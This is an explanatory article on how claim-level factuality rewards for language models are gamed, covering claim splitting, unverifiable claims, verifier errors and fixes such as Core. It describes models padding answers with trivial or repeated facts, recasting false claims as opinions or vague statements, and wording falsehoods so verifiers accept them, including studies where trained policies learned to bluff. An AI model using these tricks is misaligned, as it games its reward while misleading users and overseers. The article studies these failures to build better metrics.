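# How Claim-Based Factuality Rewards Are Gamed: Claim Splitting, Uncheckable Claims and Verifier Errors

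## How a claim-level factuality reward is computed and where it can be gamed

A factuality reward is a training score that should rise as a language model's answers become more accurate. In the common kind, a program splits an answer into short claims, looks up evidence for each, labels each by whether the evidence supports it, and combines the labels into one number. Training then adjusts the model to raise that number. Developers want such a score because language models still write fluent falsehoods, and because a long answer is rarely all true or all false.

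A model can raise its factuality score without becoming more accurate by adding facts that nobody would dispute, repeating the same fact, turning risky statements into opinions that the scoring program skips, or wording a false statement so that it passes the check. Researchers call it reward hacking when a training score rises but the quality it stands for does not. Each of these tricks exploits a particular step in the scoring.

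### From an answer to a number

The method was first used to grade finished models. Its first widely used version was *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked model-written biographies of named people against Wikipedia. Biographies suited the test because they consist mostly of specific statements. Whole sentences were too large to grade as single units because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

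To compute the score, a language model first rewrites the answer as a list of claims, short statements that someone could check one at a time. The score depends a good deal on how finely the model splits the answer. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which introduces a later metric of the same family, gives an example from a rival metric called SAFE, whose splitter produced four claims about one museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. The last claim contains the other three, but SAFE counts all four. VeriScore's own splitter leaves out opinions and advice.

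Retrieval comes next. FActScore pulls passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore sends each claim to Google Search as a query and keeps up to ten results.

A verifier, usually another language model, then reads each claim beside its evidence and labels it. The claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with some part, and unverifiable if the evidence does not settle it. Many pipelines reduce these to two labels. Song and colleagues merged contradicted and unverifiable claims into a single "unsupported" class because human annotators labeled only nine of 320 claims as contradicted. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a true claim then gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. The final score therefore depends on verifier coverage, the share of an answer's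 claims that the pipeline both extracts and has the evidence to settle.

What remains is counting. If an answer yields T claims and the verifier marks S of them supported, its factual precision is

P = S/T.

One of the assumptions Min and colleagues list for this formula is that every fact has equal weight. A statement naming a painter's most famous picture counts as much as a statement that she painted.

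Human graders gave ChatGPT's biographies a precision of 58.3%, against 42.5% for the older InstructGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. For ChatGPT, they marked 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant to the prompt, with refusals making up the rest. Precision is the supported share divided by the sum of all three, so irrelevant facts lowered the score. Human grading cost about four dollars per answer, and Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that was cheap enough to run thousands of times. In that version, a model looks at one fact with some retrieved passages and labels it true or false. It has no "irrelevant" label, so a fact that is true but off-topic no longer lowers the score.

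The automatic version's average scores came within two percentage points of the human averages, but in an average, a wrongly accepted claim cancels a wrongly rejected one. With ChatGPT as the checker, most of the mistakes were false acceptances, in which it labelled an unsupported fact as supported. Such errors are tolerable when ranking a dozen models, as long as the order is right. They matter more in training, because each answer is scored individually and one with a falsely accepted claim earns credit for an unsupported claim.

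Precision also ignores what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, and advised anyone using FActScore to report the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to it. Their illustration is a biography of Mary I of England that scores high and never explains how she got back into the line of succession. A proper measure of recall would need a list of everything a good answer should contain, and for most questions nobody has such a list. SAFE, and VeriScore after it, used a fixed budget K instead:

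R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

The second formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models produce in each domain, and Amatya and colleagues fix it at 20 for biographies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider K semi-arbitrary and prefer to report S itself, which they call the detail level. Both approaches measure completeness only by counting supported claims, so when K is 20, any twenty supported claims give full recall.

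### One biography, six scores

Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known painter, and the model's answer contains ten claims. Six are true and useful, and four are false. The verifier labels all ten correctly, so precision is 6/10, or 0.60. The table shows how the score changes when the model changes the answer, with K set to 20.

| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | Recall | F1@20 | True, useful facts |
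|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Ten obvious facts added | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 |
| One true fact restated ten times | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Two false claims recast as opinions | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Two false claims worded so that the verifier accepts them | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 6 |
| Two false claims corrected | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 8 |

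A response about the painter could add obvious facts, such as that she was a person, that she was alive during her career, or that painters use paint. Each would pass verification, though nobody asked for it. Restating a claim works just as well if the pipeline does not check for duplicates. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted "was a community leader" and the ungrammatical "was an community leader" from a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, and credited both. Adding easy or repeated true claims to raise a score is called padding, and a supported claim that does not address the question is called a filler claim.

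A model can remove a false claim from the count by replacing it with an opinion. If the answer falsely states that the painter won a medal in 1908, the model can write instead that her work deserved the highest honours. A splitter that skips opinions then finds one claim fewer, so the denominator shrinks, but the reader may well come away with the same false impression.

The fifth row depends on the verifier's weaknesses. The model might write that the painter was "among those honoured" with the 1908 medal, while the search returns a page that lists her as an entrant that year. A weak verifier accepts the claim because the name, the year and the medal appear together on the page.

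For comparison, the last row shows the behavior the reward is meant to encourage, where the model learns the right facts and replaces two falsehoods with them. This gives a precision of 0.80, the same as adding ten platitudes or ten repetitions, or disguising two falsehoods well. Its F1@20 is 0.53, against 0.80 for padding. Nobody can tell from precision alone which of these happened, and correcting an error requires knowledge that the model may not have.

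### When an added claim pays

Padding follows a simple rule. Take an answer with S supported claims out of T, and add one more claim that the verifier will mark supported with probability q. Expected precision becomes (S + q)/(T + 1). This is larger than S/T when T(S + q) > S(T + 1), and after cancelling the common term ST the condition is

q > S/T.

Adding a claim to a response raises its expected precision if and only if the claim's probability of being marked supported, q, is higher than the current precision, P. If the response already has T claims, the expected change is (q − P)/(T + 1).

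In the painter example, adding a claim raises expected precision only if its chance of passing is above 0.60. A platitude with a 99% chance of passing raises expected precision from 0.60 to about 0.64. A true and interesting detail of her childhood that survives only in a parish archive may have a one in ten chance, because the search will probably find nothing, and including it lowers expected precision to about 0.55. The condition depends only on how likely the verifier is to accept the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true or useful, so restating a fact that has already passed is about the safest way to raise expected precision.

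The rule also implies that models with low precision gain the most from adding claims, because more kinds of claim raise their precision and each one raises it by more. The gains shrink as precision rises. The painter's biography needs ten sure facts to reach 0.80, thirty to reach 0.90 and seventy to reach 0.95. Still, a language model can easily write seventy true but trivial claims, which take up only a few pages.

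By the same rule, removing a claim from the count raises expected precision when the claim's chance of passing is below the current average. A model can do this by recasting a doubtful claim as an opinion, or by giving a short or vague answer that keeps only the safest material. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a sharp drop in answer length early in training under a reward that a model could satisfy by giving only claims it was confident about. Deletion is sometimes what a user would want. A model that drops its four false claims about the painter and keeps the six true ones has improved its answer, and it scores 1.00. But it would also score 1.00 if it kept only one true claim and dropped the other nine.

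Recall at a fixed budget looks like the natural remedy for short answers, and against them it works. The one-claim biography has perfect precision and an F1@20 of about 0.10. But the remedy makes padding easier. As long as S is below K, the formula for F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and the calculation that gave the padding rule now gives a much lower bar:

q > S/(T + K).

For the painter this is 6/30, or 0.20. Under F1@20, a new claim therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of passing, compared with 60% under precision alone, so even a guess that will probably fail can still be worth including. This incentive weakens only when the answer reaches K supported claims, because recall can rise no further.

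### How training reaches these answers

A model can learn to game the reward without working out how, because reinforcement learning makes the model in training (the policy) more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". Training then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage.

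Suppose the policy writes four biographies of the painter. Two are plain and score 0.60 each. By chance, a third phrases two doubtful claims as opinions and scores 0.75, and a fourth rambles through generalities about painting and scores 0.80. The average is about 0.69. Before any division, the plain answers are 0.09 below the average, the hedged one is 0.06 above it and the rambling one is 0.11 above it. Training therefore moves the policy towards hedging and rambling, although all four answers contain the same six useful facts. In the next round, rambling is a little more common and the average is a little higher, so an answer has to ramble more to beat it.

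Padding has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it, and sampling more answers per question makes that more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than earlier methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, while Chen and colleagues, who apply a version of GRPO without the division to factuality, draw four. The standard objective also penalises the policy for straying far from a reference model, which slows any shift towards padding. Only an experiment can show whether the policy learns to pad in a given training run.

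### Three grades of evidence

The published evidence on gaming answers different questions, and it is easy to read a weak result as a strong one.

Showing that a score can be gamed is the weakest kind of finding, because arithmetic or a handwritten text is enough to establish it. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect precision. This exposes a real defect in the metric but doesn't show what a trained model will do. In theory, some policy will exploit almost any factuality score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a training score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, a score and a true reward meet this condition only if one of them is constant.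 The practical question is whether ordinary training leads to a policy that exploits the score.

A stronger finding is that a model can learn to game the score when trained to. Jiang and colleagues also showed this, by tuning models on trivial and repetitive biographies. Such an experiment shows that a model can learn the exploit, that the exploit works on new subjects, and that the metric doesn't detect it. But the researchers supplied the idea, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy would find the exploit on its own.

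The strongest finding is that a policy learns the exploit from the reward alone. In early experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes is wrote that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. To show that training caused this kind of change, an experimenter has to compare the policy before and after training, using a measure of quality that the reward does not include. Chen and colleagues used the win rate, how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. When they trained on precision alone, precision rose but the win rate was 43.5%, below the 50% that would mean no change.

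Some results fall between these grades. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the reward that Chen and colleagues designed, and found that biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards. The reward plainly favours padding, and nobody had told the model to pad. But the untrained model also writes filler. Judging by their counts of supported claims before and after a relevance filter, the untrained model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography and the trained model about 1.1. On a second set of general fact-seeking questions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. These results are good evidence that the score can be gamed, but rather thin evidence that the policy had learned to game it. However, their run lasted only about a tenth as many steps as the original, and the model might have learned to pad more in a longer run.

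## Unverifiable and uncounted claims, 2023 to 2026

Padding raises a score by adding claims to it, but a policy can also gain by keeping claims out. The splitter may skip a claim, which then goes uncounted, or the verifier may label it unverifiable, in which case the score's designer has to decide how much it counts.

### What each checker leaves out

FActScore leaves out very little of an answer, since its automatic version gives every statement it extracts one of only two labels. Min and colleagues could do this partly because biographies contain few opinions, and partly because they defined the score relative to a chosen source. A statement counts if Wikipedia supports it, whether or not it is true.

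Opinions usually count as errors under FActScore, so a model can't reliably use them to avoid penalties. Min and colleagues looked at 30 statements from PerplexityAI that human annotators had marked as unsupported, a label that lowers the score equally whatever the reason for it. Thirteen conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia, seven were absent from the relevant pages, and five were subjective, such as a journalist's praise of an actor that PerplexityAI had copied without the quotation marks.

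FActScore leaves out refused questions because it averages only over the prompts that a model answers. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the prompts became more obscure. On a test with half its prompts from each of those extremes, ChatGPT would average 48% if it answered everything and 80% if it refused every question about an obscure person. Min and colleagues suspected that refusals had helped ChatGPT and PerplexityAI in this way. Amatya and colleagues found that the reported score of KnowRL, a later training method, also rose because its metric excludes refusals.

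SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, covers topics beyond biographies and checks claims against Google Search. According to Song and colleagues, it reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and adds two steps. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, because a search for "he won the award" returns nothing useful. The model then drops any claim it classifies as too irrelevant to the question to be worth checking. Wei and colleagues justified the second step with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and adds that the Nile is in Egypt.

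The relevance check is a direct defence against filler claims, which FActScore's automatic version credits in full. But it removes false claims as readily as true ones. If a biography of a painter digresses into the history of her home town and gets the dates wrong, a strict relevance check deletes the errors before they reach the verifier, so they don't lower the score. The check can also misjudge relevance. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's pipeline on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant, such as the building dates of a Sicilian castle in an answer about beautifully furnished castles. The other removed claims were tautologies or not claims at all. Five texts are too few to give a reliable error rate.

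VeriScore filters earlier, by having its splitter extract only what Song and colleagues call verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity the reader needs. Song and colleagues wanted scoring to be fair. For example, an explanation of plant pigments may compare one of them to a superhero cape, and a checker that treats this as a factual claim will mark it unsupported and lower the score of a good answer. The number of claims extracted varies widely with the kind of text. GPT-4's creative stories yielded 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, its replies to ordinary user requests 0.92, and its continuations of non-fiction books 2.31.

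In 360 comparisons between VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims, human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times. This probably overstates VeriScore's advantage a little, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The check might have removed some of the trivia that the raters complained about, such as "3.2 is a number".

VeriScore's filter also lets a policy hide a doubtful claim in an opinion, as in the example of the painter's medal. The policy cannot do this with a whole answer, since VeriScore gives zero to an answer without supported claims, and the fixed recall budget K rewards keeping some facts. But it can do it with the statements most likely to fail. The boundary of what counts as a verifiable claim is also unclear. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one, and they were unsure whether a sentence saying that a 1968 victory "solidified"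 Chuck Norris's reputation contains one state or several.

The filter selects claims that someone could check in principle, which doesn't guarantee that evidence exists. Human annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues and found that the evidence supported 176 and left 135 unsettled. More searching hardly helped when Song and colleagues re-examined 15 of the unsettled claims. Reading the full web pages behind the search results confirmed one claim. Two were too vague to check, and further searches on the remaining 12 found only a weak contradiction of one.

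### Three ways to score an unverifiable claim

With 42% of claims unsettled, the score depends heavily on how the designer treats those claims. Let S, C and U be the numbers of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims in an answer. The table shows scores for an answer with six supported, two contradicted and two unverifiable claims, before and after the model turns the two contradicted claims into unverifiable ones.

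| Treatment of an unverifiable claim | Score | Original answer | Contradicted claims made unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | S/(S + C + U) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Left out | S/(S + C) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Counted as acceptable | (S + U)/(S + C + U) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The reader learns nothing new from the second answer, which still contains only six supported facts, but two of the three treatments give it a perfect score. FActScore and VeriScore both count unverifiable claims as wrong, so this change does not raise the score under either. A reward variant from late 2025 penalises only contradictions, so it does not penalise unverifiable claims.

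A model can easily make a claim unverifiable. Annotators in Song and colleagues' study found two common reasons why evidence failed to settle a claim. Some claims were too general, such as one about a systematic review on nicotine that did not identify the review. Others combined two facts that never appeared together in the search results. A model that is unsure whether the painter it is describing won a medal in 1908 can instead write that a provincial society once recognised her work, or that her travels shaped her use of colour. Both claims sound informative, and a search is unlikely to contradict either.

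A recall term weakens the incentive but does not remove it. When precision excludes unverifiable claims and is combined with recall at K = 20, the change in the table still raises F1@20, but only from 0.43 to 0.46, because the number of supported claims stays at six.

The treatments also differ in what they encourage a model to add. Suppose the verifier will mark a new claim supported with probability s, contradicted with probability c, and unverifiable otherwise. If unverifiable claims count as wrong, the padding rule applies as before, with s in place of q. Under the other two treatments, adding the claim raises the expected score on these conditions:

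- left out: s/(s + c) > current score
- counted as acceptable: 1 − c > current score

Suppose the original answer about the painter gains either the true detail from the parish archive or an invented one. The true detail has a 10% chance of being supported and, say, a 2% chance of being contradicted. The invented detail has no chance of being supported and the same chance of being contradicted. If unverifiable claims count as wrong, adding either detail lowers the expected score by about 0.05. If they are left out, the score stays within 0.002 of 0.75. If they count as acceptable, either detail raises the score from 0.80 to about 0.82. The two details score almost the same under each treatment because the verifier has almost no information about either.

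The treatment of unverifiable claims can greatly change precision scores on real text. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked up to ten claims per article in samples of them. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini articles whose subjects have a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Averaged over the articles, precision is 68.4% if unverifiable claims count as wrong and 97.1% if they are left out. It would be about 99% if they counted as acceptable.

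Leaving out the unverifiable claims also hides how the articles change with distance from the starting point, Vannevar Bush. Two links away, the evidence supported 84.6% of claims and 14.4% were unverifiable. Six links away, it supported 56.0% and 43.0% were unverifiable. Precision calculated without the unverifiable claims fell only from 98.7% to 96.5%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model asserts no more falsehoods about remote subjects and that the evidence just doesn't cover what it knows. This is possible, but the figures fit equally well with a model that invents more about obscure subjects, in details that no reference work would contradict.

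### What counting them as wrong costs

Counting unverifiable claims as wrong avoids rewarding vagueness, but it also penalizes true facts that are thinly documented. A policy trained this way loses reward for a fact recorded only in a parish archive, just as it does for an invented one, and over many updates it should learn to leave both out.

Of the 1,000 subjects in Saeed and Razniewski's random sample, 433 had no Wikipedia page, so a checker confined to Wikipedia would have had no article on them. Searching a vetted list of other sites, including encyclopedias, government pages, academic publishers and news agencies, produced usable evidence for 311 of these subjects. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about them and contradicted 0.6%. Saeed and Razniewski also note that Wikipedia leans towards Western subjects and under-represents the Global South. The topic with the weakest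 coverage in their study, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, had the most unverifiable claims. In Llama-3.3-70B's articles on that topic, 35.1% of claims were unverifiable.

Whether a claim is found to be supported depends on the kind of claim as well as its subject. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims that VeriScore had processed. The supported ones read like sentences from an encyclopedia, and search results often matched them almost word for word. The unsupported ones tended to connect one thing to another. For example, one claim said that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. A reward that counts such claims as wrong therefore probably favours lists of documented facts over explanation, though Song and colleagues evaluated finished models and did not train any.

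Verifiers also mistakenly reject claims that the evidence supports. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims independently. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators also counted unsettled claims as unsupported, so the 35% it wrongly rejected were claims they thought the evidence supported, and this figure excludes true claims that lacked evidence. Broader evidence reduces the problem but makes the score depend on the choice of source. Amatya and colleagues saw precision fall by about twenty points when they replaced web search with Wikipedia.

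### When silence counts as refutation

A three-label checker works only if its verifier distinguishes missing evidence from contrary evidence. Saeed and Razniewski allow their verifier to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. A claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives the date as 1850, but the verdict is "insufficient" if the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. Without such a rule, they argue, a language model tends to treat a missing mention as a contradiction, which inflates the number of apparent falsehoods and confuses gaps in the evidence with errors by the model being checked.

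They put the rule into the verifier's prompt with three worked examples and added a program to correct verdicts that broke it. If the verifier labeled a claim refuted but wrote that the evidence "does not mention" it, or used a similar phrase, the program changed the verdict to insufficient. It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

Min and colleagues had treated the same situation in the opposite way. PerplexityAI had listed *Cleopatra* among the films of the actress Julia Faye, and neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentioned the other. Min and colleagues called this a page-level contradiction, reasoning that Wikipedia should have mentioned the fact if it were true. This is sensible for a notable film credit. But they applied the same label to a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, and an omission there is much weaker evidence that the claim is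 false.

The disagreement comes down to how complete the source is. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true before anyone checks, that the source records true facts of this kind with probability d, and that it never records false ones. If the source is silent, the chance that the claim is true becomes

0.6(1 − d)/(0.6(1 − d) + 0.4).

If the source would record a true film credit 95% of the time, its silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 60% to 7%. If it would record a true charitable donation only 20% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to 55%. A rule that silence never refutes a claim therefore ignores strong evidence against the film credit, while a rule that it always does would reject the donation claim even though it is still more likely true than false. A verifier could in principle estimate d, the probability that the source would record a true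 claim, for each kind of claim, but neither FActScore nor LLMpedia attempts this.

Saeed and Razniewski's rule determines how a claim is labeled, but not how the label affects the score. Claims labeled insufficient lower their "true rate" of 68.4% but are excluded from their precision. Their splitter is also prompted to skip opinions, hedged language and vague statements. This is harmless in a survey of articles written without any reward, but in training it would let a model remove a doubtful claim from the count by adding "possibly".

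Even with the rule, the verifier's refuted verdicts were its least reliable. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 93.9% of the insufficient verdicts, 87.9% of the supported ones and 81.8% of the refuted ones. On a smaller set based on other websites, agreement on refuted claims was seven out of ten. A reward that used this verifier and penalised only contradictions would therefore depend entirely on its refuted verdicts.

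### A discount for systematic hedging

Another response is to penalise hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for image captions of a few hundred words. A judge model lists the differences between the trained model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image and records the errors in both captions. In the version used for the hedging experiment, the reward is above one half when the trained model's caption has fewer or less serious errors than the reference, and below one half when it has more.

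Two rules in the design keep captions from scoring high by saying little. If the judge finds no differences, the caption receives a neutral reward, because full marks would favour captions too bland to contradict anything. The judge is also instructed to count "red or orange" as an error when the image plainly shows red. If the image really is unclear, the caption can say so without penalty.

The reward R then goes through one more step:

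R ← R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − f)).

Here n is the number of hedges that a program finds in the caption, and f is the number allowed without penalty, which is one per 90 words, rounded down. The allowance exists because some uncertainty is natural in a long description. The program searches for a fixed list of expressions, including "possibly", "appears", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and for alternatives such as one colour or another. A 200-word caption is allowed two hedges. If it contains seven, the five extra hedges multiply its reward by about 0.61, which lowers a reward of 0.80 to 0.49.

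The trained model produced 1.75 hedges per hundred words without the discount and 0.89 with it. For a 200-word caption, that is a drop from about 3.5 hedges to 1.8, just inside the allowance of two. The policy seems to have cut its hedging only about as far as the discount required.

The effects on accuracy were small and mixed. On 160 test images, false visual claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger validation set, the gap between the model's errors and those in the reference captions grew from 0.52 to 0.68. The test counts a claim as false only if the image contradicts it. Ambiguous cases pass, so the test might miss a false claim that the model had made vague.

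These figures show that the discount reduces hedging, but they compare only two trained models, so they cannot show whether the undiscounted reward had pushed hedging above its starting level. *ClaimDiff-RL* also acknowledges that a model may learn to hedge in ways that the program does not detect. For example, "a warm-toned garment" avoids committing to a colour without using any expression on the word list.

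The method would be harder to apply to factual text. The judge of a caption has the whole image, so it can usually determine whether the model had grounds for doubt, but a verifier with ten search results often cannot. For example, a historian who writes that a painter "probably" trained in Paris may be describing the evidence accurately, yet if the reward discounted "probably", the same sentence would score higher without it.

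### Measuring the drift in training

Few published studies appear to measure language models drifting towards unverifiable claims in long factual answers. The clearest direct observation of a related drift comes from short, artificial tasks. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with GRPO on problems with two possible verdicts, only one of which a program could confirm. In one task, the model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. A program can check a "buggy" verdict because the model must supply an input on which the function fails, but no finite set of tests can prove a "correct" verdict right. The model receives a fixed reward b for answering "correct", without any check, and a reward r for answering "buggy" if the function fails on the supplied input.

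On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt pays r with probability p, the rate at which the model's examples pass. So the honest answer pays more on average when

pr/b > 1.

This comparison predicted the outcomes well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, but most that started well below it did. Bottman and Oblomkov defined collapse as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the problems where bluffing was possible. In a logic task with p = 0.66, they set the rewards so that pr/b was 0.92, so a successful honest answer received about 1.4 times as much reward as a bluff. The honest share still fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 training steps it had recovered to 47% at most. When unproved verdicts received no reward, models on the logic tasks stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

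On an easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. The classifier could still predict the correct verdict from those activations after honesty had collapsed, so the models had not simply lost the ability to tell the difference.

The same comparison can be used to predict when a factuality reward favors vague claims. Let a supported claim earn 1, a wrong claim 0 and an unverifiable claim b, and let p be the chance that a specific claim passes. The model gains by being vague when p is less than b. If unverifiable claims count as wrong, b is 0 and the model never gains by being vague. If they count as acceptable, b is 1 and the model gains whenever a specific claim is less than certain to pass. If they are left out of the count, they don't change the score, so b is in effect the current score. At a score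 of 0.75, the model then gains by blurring any claim that would have less than a 75% chance of being supported once the evidence settles it.

This prediction is an inference. Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards themselves in order to study bluffing, and each of their answers contained one verdict. In a biography with thirty claims, the policy receives one reward for the whole answer, so the signal that favours making any one claim vague is much weaker. The policy can also raise its reward in other ways, such as padding. Whether it would favour vagueness over these alternatives under a realistic factuality reward is an empirical question.

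Answering it would require counts of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims before and after training, and the share of sentences from which the splitter extracted no claims. Scores with two labels do not provide these figures. For example, if training turned every contradicted claim in an answer into an unverifiable one, VeriScore's precision and its count of unsupported claims would both stay the same.

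## Repeated, trivial and misleadingly combined facts, 2024

A claim-based score can mislead even when the splitter finds every claim and the verifier labels each one correctly. Some true claims give the reader almost no information, and some that are true separately form a false account when combined in a paragraph. Several studies from 2024 measured these problems and tried to fix them, mostly by changing how the pipeline splits an answer or which claims it counts.

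### Biographies without information

In a study posted in 2024 and published in July 2025, Jiang and colleagues set out to build models that write almost nothing but trivial facts. They began by writing two bad biographies of each of five people by hand. One contained only statements that are true of nearly everyone, such as that the footballer Adil Rami exists, has a name and can move. The other restated a single easy fact, such as that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian, in about twenty ways.

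They gave these examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it write five more texts in each style for each of about a thousand people. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts. The training data paired every text with FActScore's ordinary request for a biography, so the tuned models wrote trivia without being asked for it.

Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%. Tuning the model on uninformative text raised the score to 83.0%, and tuning it on repetitive text raised it to 78.0%. GPT-2 has very little factual knowledge, but it scored 82.2% when tuned on uninformative text, 28 points above normal Mistral. When tuned on repetitive text, it scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it, whereas it can write that someone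 "has a name" without any knowledge of them.

SAFE's relevance check did not help. Under SAFE, normal Mistral biographies scored 61.7%, uninformative ones 84.8% and repetitive ones 80.6%. The check removes off-topic claims, but a statement that Adil Rami exists is relevant to his biography, so it stays. Gains were smaller where normal answers already scored well. On medical questions, for example, normal answers scored 83.4% and uninformative ones 83.6%. The padding rule would predict this if the added claims passed about as often as the existing ones.

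In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues mixed trivia with real content. They took ordinary biographies, extracted the claims that FActScore had marked supported, and had ChatGPT falsify each one with probability one half. GPT-4o joined the claims back into readable text, and the researchers appended sentences from the tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. A policy in training would probably produce something closer to this than to a page of pure trivia, because the text still reads like a biography and still gives the reader false claims.

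### How Core selects claims

The proposed fix, called Core, sits between the splitter and the verifier and selects which claims count. It relies on entailment, where one statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Language models can be trained to estimate whether this holds.

Core starts by testing whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, because splitters sometimes invent claims. It then gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is:

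w(c) = −log P(c | H).

H is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain. For biographies it has nine entries, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. P(c | H) is the estimated probability that claim c is true of someone, given only the statements in H. The weight is close to zero for a claim that nearly everyone satisfies and large for a rare distinction. Core makes the weight slightly negative if an entry in H already implies the claim.

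The last step is to pick a set of claims. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core selects claim i and 0 if it does not. Core solves for the selection that

maximizes Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

The constraint prevents Core from selecting two claims when one follows from the other. Paraphrases follow from each other, so Core can select only one of them. The verifier checks the selected claims, and the score is the share it judges to be supported.

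Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, from which a splitter produces four claims:

- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was a pilot.

Each claim entails all those below it, so Core can select only one. If all four had the same weight, any choice would be equally good, and the solver might keep "he was a pilot". Core therefore gives more surprising claims more weight. Suppose the four claims have chances of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 of being true of an arbitrary famous person. With natural logarithms, the weights are 9.9, 9.2, 7.6 and 3.9, so Core keeps the full claim with the mission and the year.

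This also removes partial credit. If the sentence had given the year as 1968, three of the four claims would be true, and the original method would score it 0.75. Core would check only the full claim and score it zero. That is reasonable for padding but harsh for a small error, and in training it could discourage detail. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting everything except the year right, and a 70% chance of getting the year right if the rest is right. Leaving out the year gives an expected score of 0.95 under both methods. Including it lowers the expected score to about 0.88 without Core and about 0.67 with it.

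The weighting also catches texts that list every possible answer to an uncertain question, a trick included in the repetitive examples. A text that says a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails gets one of two claims right. If the splitter also produces the combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects it over the two separate claims because its probability is lower than the product of theirs. The combined claim is false, so the text scores zero instead of 50%.

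The table gives Mistral's scores before and after Jiang and colleagues added Core, in percent.

| Test | Normal text | Uninformative text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
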